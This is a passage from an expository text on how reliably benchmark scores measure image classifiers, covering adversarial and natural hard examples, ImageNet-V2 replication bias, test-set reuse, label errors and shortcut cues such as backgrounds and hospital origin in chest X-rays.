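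One way to test this is to check whether the same images fool other networks. The evolved patterns of 2014 did so far more often than the dotted canvases that Gupta, Pandya and colleagues made in 2026, so by this measure the canvases look more like bugs. Training new networks on the images would be a more direct test, but nobody seems to have tried it with either kind.

Researchers also disagree about what a non-robust feature is. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, one can construct another that takes the same values on all real data but changes wildly right next to those data points. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features may be closely tied to meaningful ones. A network might respond to a small pattern that looks meaningless by itself but normally occurs as part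 of a recognisable shape. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which challenges the whole account, describes extracted non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people.

In another reply to the relabelling experiment, Eric Wallace trained networks on another model's errors, or on its answers to pictures from an unrelated dataset, and they too did well on the real test set. A network can evidently learn much from another network's answers even when they look wrong to us. Some of the accuracy in the relabelling experiment may therefore come from information in the first classifier's answers. Still, the first classifier had learned that information from ordinary pictures, and it helped to classify new ones.

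### Real photographs that networks get wrong

Contrived inputs are too rare to affect an average much, but ordinary photographs can't be dismissed as rare. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that networks misclassify. DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network that was not used to select them, got about 2% right. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of the ImageNet-A pictures right.

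They downloaded labelled photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran two copies of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear and picked clear photographs by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions left 1,452, from which they picked 80.

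One objection is that ImageNet-A contains only photographs selected because a network misclassified them. Suppose a network is right on 99% of a million photographs. It will score 0% on the 10,000 it gets wrong, although its accuracy on the full million hasn't changed. For dragonflies, filtering for these errors removed 89% of the photographs, and the final 80 are about 0.1% of the original number. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a score of 2% on ImageNet-A about how often a network would misclassify a dragonfly.

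Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the photographs also fool networks of other designs, so the errors are not peculiar to ResNet-50. But networks would also share errors if the photographs were simply difficult. The human score suggests that most of them are not very difficult for people, although the researchers deliberately kept photographs they found clear. They selected for a large gap between people and networks and found plenty of examples, but measuring how common such photographs are requires a new test set that nobody has filtered by the networks' answers.

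ImageNet-A also differs statistically from ImageNet. On a standard measure of the difference between image collections, it is about 50 away from the ImageNet validation set, while the validation and test sets are about 1 apart. Unusual scenes may account for some of this. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) attributes much of the difficulty to large or cluttered backgrounds. A system that first located the object reached 53.95% accuracy. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) proposes instead that the photographs contain textures that networks associate with other classes.

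Hendrycks and colleagues selected images for ImageNet-A by low confidence in the right class, which doesn't guarantee high confidence in a wrong one. To collect confident errors, they built a companion set, ImageNet-O, with 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's thousand classes. They kept only photographs that ResNet-50 assigned to one of the thousand classes with high confidence. DenseNet-121's confidence was barely better than chance at separating these from ordinary ImageNet pictures. The photographs are a natural counterpart to the fooling images, and the same objection applies to them, since the researchers chose them for ResNet-50's mistaken confidence.

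### Using adversarial examples to check a test score

*Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) presents a method that uses adversarial examples to detect adaptive overfitting, which inflates a test score when researchers repeatedly choose models by the same test set. Almost every network is easy to fool, whether or not researchers have overfitted it to the test set, so the method corrects for the errors that the attack itself creates.

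Their attack shifts a picture by a few pixels. If a network classifies a test picture correctly, the program looks for a small shift that causes an error. It leaves misclassified pictures where they are. This raises the error rate, because correct pictures have now moved onto incorrect ones. To compensate, the program gives each misclassified picture $x$ a weight of

$$h(x)=\frac{1}{1+n(x)}$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of neighbouring pictures that the attack would move onto $x$. If the network and the test set are independent, the weighted error has the same expected value as the ordinary test error.

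Suppose there are six possible pictures, all equally likely. A network misclassifies one of them, and the attack can shift two of the others onto it. The true error rate is 1/6. After the attack, the network misclassifies three of the six pictures, but each has a weight of 1/3, so the weighted error is still 1/6. Now suppose that researchers have tuned the network to a test set of only the five pictures it gets right. The test error is zero, but the attack still shifts two of the five onto the misclassified picture, so the weighted error is 2/5 × 1/3, or about 13%. The gap between zero and 13% reveals the overfitting, because the attack shifts pictures onto one that the researchers had not tuned the network on.

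The calculation assumes that a slightly shifted picture keeps its label and is as likely to occur as the original. This is plausible for ImageNet photographs, whose collectors did not require the object to be centred. Werpachowski and colleagues first checked the method on the training pictures of VGG16, an ImageNet network, and it detected the network's dependence on them with 99.9994% confidence. On the 50,000 test pictures it detected no dependence. The p-value was 0.96, and a value near zero would have indicated overfitting.

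That null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method also failed to detect overfitting to the training pictures when the researchers gave it only about as many of them as there are test pictures. Werpachowski and colleagues accept that the method may be too weak, though they think overfitting to such a large test set by hand would be difficult.

An earlier version of the paper reported overfitting on CIFAR-10. The researchers enlarged the pictures to leave room for shifts and trained one network design 1,250 times. Single runs were inconclusive, but averaging over all the runs gave a p-value of 0.028. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, the p-value was 0.70, though that set has only 2,000 pictures and the method is less sensitive with small sets. The final version omits CIFAR-10 because its pictures are centred, so a shifted picture is less likely than the original.

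The published NeurIPS reviews of *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (2019) concern the submitted version, which still included a CIFAR-10 result. One reviewer accepted the result as strong evidence of overfitting. Another thought that shifts were too limited a form of attack and that the work was somewhat premature. The researchers later dropped the CIFAR-10 result, so it gives little reason to distrust CIFAR-10 scores. Even reliably detecting overfitting would not by itself show that scores were greatly inflated.

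### What fooling does establish

Being fooled does show that a network's rule for a class differs from the human concept. For example, a network that had learned the overall structure of a remote control should become less confident when an image repeats the buttons too many times, but extra copies often made networks more confident. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features more than the global structure of objects.

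People seem able to notice some of the cues that networks use, even if they would not accept them as sufficient evidence for the label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. Their guesses were well above chance for most of the images.

Fooling also shows that a test score is weak evidence of how a network handles inputs from outside the test distribution. The digit network had a low error rate on MNIST but still read static as digits. Nguyen and colleagues ask in their introduction how networks perform on types of images other than those used to train and test them, and fooling images are direct evidence on that question.

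How much this matters depends on who chooses the inputs. Someone sorting holiday photographs will probably never come across a fooling image. Nguyen and colleagues were worried about security cameras that recognise faces, and about websites that hide patterns in their backgrounds to mislead image search engines. In those cases an attacker decides how often contrived pictures appear, so accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how often the system will be wrong.

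## Do image classifiers score as well on a fresh test set?

Researchers have tested image classifiers on the same few sets of ordinary photographs for years, which could have inflated the scores. The most direct check is to run existing networks on new pictures collected in the same way, as Recht and colleagues did for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Later work traced most of the ImageNet drop to how the team had selected the new pictures, and there is little evidence that reuse had inflated the old scores.

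### Two rebuilt test sets

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues took new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Paid students had labelled the original pictures, so two graduate students on the team labelled the new ones. For ImageNet, the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave them much the same instructions as the original workers had received.

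The new CIFAR-10 set has 2,000 pictures, and the new ImageNet set, now known as ImageNet-V2, has 10,000. The researchers kept both small in case the original teams had already taken most of the easy pictures from these sources. The table shows how some of the classifiers scored.

| Dataset | Classifier | Original set | New set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (not a deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
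| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet, the best on the original set | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 110-layer ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

Researchers also report top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the original test set to 90% on the fresh one. The best entry in the 2013 ImageNet contest had scored 89% on the original pictures, so the drop equalled about five years of progress.

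### Three possible causes

Let $S$ be the original test set and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution it came from, and let $S'$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ be the new ones. Recht and colleagues split the difference in error into three parts. Arranged so that a drop in accuracy comes out positive, the split is

$$L_{S'}-L_S = \underbrace{(L_{S'}-L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity}}$$

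The sampling gap comes from chance in which pictures were drawn for the new test set. The distribution gap is positive if the new pictures come from a harder distribution than the old ones. The adaptivity gap is positive if researchers have fitted their models to the original test pictures, making the old score too high.

Sampling error is too small to explain the ImageNet drops. With 10,000 pictures, even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most two points either side of the measured accuracy. The new CIFAR-10 set is smaller, so sampling error might account for part of the best network's 2.9-point drop, but hardly for a drop of 8 or 12 points.

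If a network falls from 80% to 69%, its old score may have been inflated, or the new pictures may be harder. One network's scores can't separate these two remaining explanations, so Recht and colleagues compared many networks. Later networks had more opportunity to benefit from earlier results on the test set, so adaptive overfitting should have inflated their scores more.

### Did the newest networks lose the most?

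They did not. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and the scores on the two ImageNet sets lie close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

A network with 80% accuracy on the old test set should score about 88.8 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new one, and a network with 70% should score 57.5%. A gain of 10 points on the old pictures therefore came with a gain of about 11 points on pictures no researcher had seen. If the gain had come from fitting the old test pictures, the two networks would have scored about the same on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the line is steeper, with a slope of 1.69.

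The steep slope might suggest that better networks cope better with a change of pictures, but accuracy has a ceiling of 100%, and a network near the ceiling has less room to fall. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model of this. Each classifier has a skill $s$ and each picture has a difficulty, which follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of a right answer rises with skill and falls with difficulty. The classifier's accuracy is then

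$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If every picture becomes harder by the same amount, the number in the brackets falls by the same amount for every classifier.

On CIFAR-10, lowering the probit of each accuracy by 0.45 reduces 85.6% to 73.0% and 98.4% to 95.5%. The actual scores on the new test set were 73.1% and 95.5%. A uniform increase in difficulty therefore reproduces both the large drop for the weakest classifier in the table and the small drop for the best, so the slope of 1.69 is not evidence that the better networks were more robust.

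The same calculation fits ImageNet slightly less well. The increase in difficulty that explains AlexNet's drop would put PNASNet at 73.7% on the new set, but it scored 72.2%. The gap could reflect a point or two of adaptive overfitting in the best networks, or a difference in how much the old and new pictures vary in difficulty. Recht and colleagues offer the model behind this calculation only as an illustration.

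The comparison also can't detect overfitting that affects all the networks equally. If reuse of the test set had inflated every score by three points, the ranking and the slope would be the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say ruling it out would probably require a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first.

One of the CIFAR-10 networks was trained on adversarial examples. Its scores fell almost exactly on the line for the other networks, so its greater resistance to adversarial examples did not help it with new photographs.

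### Easier pictures bring the old scores back

The Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of these workers who selected it, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the class. Recht and colleagues used selection frequency in different ways to build three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same candidates, and removed any wrongly labelled pictures they noticed.

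| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The main results come from the first version because the original pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same tasks. With the clearest pictures, the networks scored slightly better than on the original set. Adaptive overfitting can't explain this, because none of the networks was fitted to any of the three versions. The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the difference between the worst and best convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

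Recht and colleagues concluded that the drops came from networks failing on slightly harder pictures. For CIFAR-10 they also tested people, whose accuracy was not significantly lower on the new pictures. For ImageNet the explanation was incomplete, because the researchers had matched or slightly exceeded the original set's selection frequencies, and by that measure the new pictures should not have been harder.

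### Noise in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain why matching failed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. With about ten workers per picture, a picture's measured selection frequency is only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select it. The errors average out to zero for any one picture, but not across pictures chosen using those estimates.

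Suppose there are 1,000 candidate pictures. For 100 clear ones, 90% of all workers would select the picture, and for the other 900, only 50% would. After ten workers have looked at each, about 19 clear pictures and 40 unclear ones will have exactly eight votes. Now suppose the original test set contains only clear pictures, some of which also get eight votes. A researcher who matches these with eight-vote candidates will mostly pick unclear ones. Both groups have a measured selection frequency of 80%, but the true average is 90% for the originals and about 63% for the replacements.

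The real candidates came from a Flickr search, whereas the original ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality check, so the same thing should happen with them. Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of the effect in a simplified case. If the true frequencies $s$ in the candidate pool follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, those in the original set follow a similar one shifted upwards, and $n$ workers rate each picture, the matched set has the distribution

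$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{original}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}(s)$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, the matched set behaves as if 29% of it had come from the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers the share is 9%, and it falls to zero only in the limit of infinitely many workers.

Recht and colleagues could not have noticed the problem by checking the average selection frequency of their finished set, because they had used the same votes to choose the pictures. Detecting it requires new votes, which Engstrom and colleagues collected from 40 workers per picture. They found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures are higher than in the earlier experiment, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only workers with a good record. The workers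 didn't know which set a picture came from, so these changes are unlikely to explain the difference between the sets.

The bias also shows up in the original votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was causing the gap.

They then estimated how the networks would have done if the true selection frequencies had matched. The average drop across all the networks was originally 11.7 points. Using the 40 votes to give clearer new pictures more weight reduced it to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, so some bias remains in that figure. A standard statistical correction for this bias gave 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true frequencies gave 3.6, with a margin of 1.5. By that last estimate, the faulty matching caused about 8 of the 11.7 points.

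Some of the remaining 3.6 points may have similar causes. The correction ignores differences in how readily workers select pictures. Also, two groups of workers, several years apart and perhaps with slightly different standards, had selected the original pictures, while only the later group had selected the new ones. The rest could come from some other distribution shift or from adaptive overfitting.

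The correction lowered the slope of the ImageNet line from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. This slightly weakens the evidence against adaptive overfitting. But even with a slope of 0.92, the bottom of the range, 10 points of progress on the old pictures would bring 9.2 points on equally clear new ones, so nearly all of the progress would be real.

The correction does not make the networks more robust, either. They still lose accuracy quickly when pictures become slightly less clear.

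### Reused test sets in competitions

Competitions on the website Kaggle come close to the experiment Recht and colleagues wanted. Kaggle randomly divides each competition's test examples into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for both, but see only their score on the public part until the competition ends. The score on the private part then decides the winner. Because the split is random, there is no distribution gap, so a public score well above the private one suggests adaptive overfitting.

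Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 that used ordinary accuracy. In all but one of these, public and private accuracy were nearly equal across the whole range of submissions. The organisers of the remaining competition confirmed that their split had not been properly random.

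Overfitting should be worst among the top-scoring submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the 10% with the highest public scores. The two scores sometimes differed for these submissions, but usually by no more than about one point. Two other competitions had larger differences. One had a public test set of only 90 examples. The other had about 4,000, but they were far from independent because they were brain recordings from just seven people.

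A stricter test did find irregularities. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Small probabilities were more common than expected, especially for the top submissions, and least common for each team's first submission. Mild adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. But the largest competitions had hundreds of thousands of test examples, so even a tiny difference could be statistically significant. Many contestants also use the same software, so their submissions are not independent.

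The ImageNet test based on adversarial examples also detected no overfitting. The competitions are only indirect evidence about ImageNet, though, because researchers have worked on its test set for much longer than a competition lasts.

Reusing a test set so much does little damage, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* suggests this is because real classifiers make similar predictions. The best of a thousand coin-flipping programs scores above 50% only because the programs make different guesses. If they all made the same guesses, the best would score no higher than the rest.

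Its other explanation is that researchers usually publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, had proposed a competition leaderboard with a similar rule. It updates a contestant's score only after a clear improvement, so contestants can't build on small gains that come from luck. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who use a test set this way are in effect already following their algorithm.

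Having many classes may also help. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), theoretical results show that more classes make a reused test set harder to overfit. That study looked at automated searches for the best training settings, which can overfit the data used to compare the settings. About 60% of the searches showed no such overfitting, but the rest did. Reuse can therefore do harm, even if it has done little on the large image benchmarks.

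### Errors in the labels

All these comparisons treat the labels as correct. If a label is wrong, a correct prediction is counted as an error, and a prediction that repeats the labelling mistake is counted as correct.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used a classifier's own probabilities to narrow down the search:

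1. They obtained predictions for each example from a model that had not been trained on it.
2. From these, they estimated how many labels in the dataset were wrong.
3. They flagged that number of examples, choosing those where the model gave the label a much lower probability than some other class.
4. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each flagged example, or at a sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

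On average, the workers rejected about half of the flagged labels. They found 2,916 errors among ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures (5.8%), 54 among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures (0.5%) and 15 among MNIST's test pictures (0.15%). The average over the ten datasets was 3.3%. These are minimum figures because the workers checked only the flagged labels.

Correcting the wrong labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did not change the ranking of the models that Northcutt and colleagues compared. But on the mislabelled pictures, larger models were more likely to reproduce the wrong labels, and did worse than smaller ones once the labels were corrected. When the researchers varied the share of these pictures in the test set, they found that a 6% increase on ImageNet would put the small ResNet-18 ahead of ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Someone choosing a model for a dataset with many wrong labels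 might therefore pick a less accurate one.

Wrong labels are only part of the problem on ImageNet. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out that many pictures show several objects but have only one label. The original workers also judged one proposed class at a time, so they could accept "passenger car" for a picture they would have called a school bus given both options. A few pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically identical.

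Beyer and colleagues used several networks to propose labels for each validation picture. They kept the original label when all the networks agreed with it. For the other 24,889 pictures, five people judged all the proposals. The resulting "ReaL" labels allow more than one right answer per picture. Each point of accuracy gained on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the networks they tested, but only 0.51 points among the more accurate half.

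Some of the later progress evidently came from learning the habits of ImageNet's labellers. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that named one of the correct objects at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Two of the best networks matched it 71.1% of the time, so they must have learned which pictures the original process tended to label "desktop computer".

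If the makers of a new test set copy the original labelling process, a network that has learned the labellers' habits will score well on the new pictures too, so the test set can't expose this kind of inflation. The straight-line relationship that Recht and colleagues found between old and new scores shows that progress carried over to new pictures with the same sort of labels, which isn't quite the same as getting better at recognising objects.

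### What the latest audits found

Most earlier attempts to relabel ImageNet were partial. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes one that covered 40% of the validation set and another that covered 20%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) presents ReImageNet, the most thorough attempt so far. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every immediately noticeable object that belonged to an ImageNet class. They had suggestions from detection and classification models, and the team revised the class definitions as problems came up.

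About 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the minimum that Northcutt and colleagues had found. The wrong labels include those of the 3.8% of pictures that show no object from any of the thousand classes. A third of all pictures show objects from more than one class.

The table gives the accuracy of some current models on the pictures with at least one valid label. The first two learned from general collections of text and images, and the others are image networks adapted to ImageNet's classes.

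| Model | Original labels | ReImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |

The new labels accept any of several objects in a picture, so we would expect every score to rise. EVA-02's score barely rose, because it lost about as much credit as it gained. The published figures imply that it gave the original label for at least 33% of the pictures where that label was wrong and a valid alternative existed. With a thousand classes, that can't be chance. Some of the wrong labels name something very similar to the right one, such as another species of snake, but EVA-02 may also have learned the labellers' habits.

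Among the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, the two best and the three worst kept their ranks. The order changed among the five in between, whose scores were close. EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth and DINOv3 from fifth to seventh.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined 66 networks trained on ImageNet's labels and found 1,892 validation pictures that all of them got wrong. (This is a different Guo from the one who led the calibration study.) According to ReImageNet, 61% of these pictures have a wrong label, 26% have a correct label but show several objects, and only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object.

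Some pictures, however, are hard even when their labels are correct. Guo took the pictures that at least 50 of the 66 networks got wrong and kept the 444 for which both ReaL and ReImageNet confirmed the label and found no other class. A separate group of 36 models classified only 44% of these correctly. ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, also seems to be genuinely difficult. In a small sample, one annotator judged 10% of its labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself. The makers of ImageNet-A had picked clear photographs by hand, which probably limited the labelling errors.

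Wrong labels may explain part of the drop that Recht and colleagues measured. By Guo's count, all 66 networks failed on 726 of the 10,000 pictures in ImageNet-V2, or 7.3%, compared with 3.8% of the original set. About two-thirds of the 726 have wrong labels, according to a separate human relabelling. Wrongly labelled pictures that every network gets wrong therefore make up about 4.8% of the new set and 2.3% of the old one. That difference alone would lower every network's score by about 2.5 points. The estimate is rough, because different people checked the two sets. It also overlaps with the effect that Engstrom and colleagues found, since workers are less likely to select a picture if its label is wrong.

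ImageNet scores remain good evidence of the progress from AlexNet to today's networks, because that progress is far larger than any of these corrections. They are much less useful for ranking the best classifiers. For 14% of the pictures, ReaL and ReImageNet differ on whether the original label is right, while EVA-02 has an error rate below 9% on both the original labels and ReImageNet's. A one-point lead among the best classifiers may therefore depend on which labels are used.

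## What do classifiers rely on when they score well?

The new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were collected by copying the original procedure, so if something besides the object gave away the label in the old pictures, it probably does so in the new ones too. A cue that predicts the label in a dataset but not in the situations where the model is meant to work is called a "shortcut". A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score well on both the old and the new test set and still fail elsewhere.

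### A cue that holds throughout the dataset

Suppose we want a classifier that tells sheep from goats. In 95% of our training pictures the background matches the animal, with sheep on grass and goats on rock. The test pictures come from the same collection, so the background matches in 95% of those too. On the farms where people will use the classifier, the background matches only half the time.

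A classifier that uses only the background scores 95% on the test set and 50% on the farms. One that uses only the animal scores 92% on both. The wrong classifier therefore gets the higher test score, even though test scores here are reliable in the usual sense. The test pictures are new to the model and drawn independently from a single distribution. Adding more of them would only measure the 95% more precisely.

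Training on these pictures also favours the background. Suppose a network can use both the animal and the background, and its mistakes about the animal are independent of the background. It minimises its average penalty by weighting each cue according to its reliability. It should be 99.5% confident when the cues agree, and follow the background with 62% confidence when they disagree, because the background is right more often. This network is perfectly calibrated on the test set, where its accuracy and average confidence are both 95%. On the farms, its average confidence is 81% and its accuracy is 50%.

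The test set contains evidence of the problem. In 500 of its 10,000 pictures the background doesn't match the animal, and the network gets every one of them wrong. But to notice this, someone has to think of sorting the pictures by background. If every sheep in the collection stood on grass and every goat on rock, there would be no mismatched pictures.

In 2019, Barbu and colleagues introduced ObjectNet, a test set that deliberately varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of objects. Networks did much worse on it than on ImageNet. Borji later re-analysed the results and found a smaller drop when the networks received the objects in isolation. Some of the original drop may therefore have come from networks naming other objects in the scene. But isolating an object also removes most of its unfamiliar background, so backgrounds may also have misled the networks.

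### Confidence from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of a picture that would keep a network confident. This meant they didn't have to decide in advance which cues to vary, as the makers of ObjectNet did. Their program blanks out pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the confidence least. The network's answer depends most on the pixels that remain longest. This would take about 4 billion runs of the network for a single ImageNet picture, so for ImageNet the program uses the gradient to choose 100 pixels to blank out at a time.

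On CIFAR-10, three networks could stay at least 99% confident when given, on average, less than 5% of an image's pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024. Four people who saw such subsets of pixels named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. People get about 94% right on whole images.

Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on nothing but these remnants. The table gives the results for ResNet18, a fairly small network.

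| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 95.2% |
| Whole | 5% of pixels, chosen by a network | 94.8% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen by a network | 5% of pixels, chosen by a network | 95.0% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 51.3% |
| Whole | 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1% |

On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of a picture's pixels to be 90% confident. Many of these pixels lay near the borders, away from the object. They traced the plate and the table behind it for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were patches of sky for a traffic light. A network of the same design trained on only 10% of each picture's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for one trained on whole pictures.

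"Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies" concludes that the remnants, the small sets of pixels that are enough for a confident classification, contain real statistical patterns that hold across the whole benchmark. If so, a network that is confident about a meaningless picture may be applying something it correctly learned from the dataset. Bamboo may nearly always come with the label "giant panda" in both the training and test sets, so a network that confidently answers "giant panda" when it detects bamboo scores well. It is wrong only when bamboo appears without a panda. On this account, the fault lies partly in the benchmark, and correcting the confidence scores will not remove it. Temperature scaling made the remnants slightly larger, but they were still meaningless to people.

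However, the 95.0% in the table probably overstates how much the pixels themselves reveal. The network that chose them had received the whole picture, and the program kept the pixels that supported that network's answer, so the choice of pixels can itself reveal the answer. The paper's results suggest that it did, since accuracy seems to have depended mainly on which network chose the pixels. A smaller network, ResNet20, reached 92.5% when trained on whole pictures, but 94.9% when trained on remnants chosen by ResNet18. ResNet18 reached only 92.5% on remnants chosen by ResNet20.

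Remnants chosen at random don't have this problem. A network trained on them was right about half the time, which is far below 95% but five times as often as guessing. A sparse set of pixels therefore carries a good deal of information about the label.

Networks typically needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on pictures they misclassified than on those they got right, so reliance on small remnants of a picture may contribute to ordinary errors. Adversarial training did not solve the problem. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing helped somewhat, raising ResNet18's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures from 75.1% to 80.4% while lowering it on ordinary ones from 95.2% to 94.2%.

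### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

A medical classifier has a clearer intended use than one trained on ImageNet, so we can test it at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

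They measured performance by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC for networks trained on X-rays from one or both of the two larger sources. All the test X-rays were new to the networks.

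| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within either hospital, the network trained on both was about as good as the network trained on that hospital alone. It scored as high as 0.931 on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the program that labelled their X-rays also counted cases in which the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

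Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-ray, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test set. We can roughly reproduce this from the mix of hospitals. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. If we draw one pneumonia case and one other X-ray at random, ranking by hospital orders them correctly about 74% of the time. In another 25% of draws, both come from the same hospital, and guessing would be right for half of those, which brings the total to about 86%.

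A network can identify which hospital an X-ray came from. One trained to do this was correct for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but the network didn't need them. When the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

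To check whether networks use this information to predict pneumonia, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of these cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the same mixture | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
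| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

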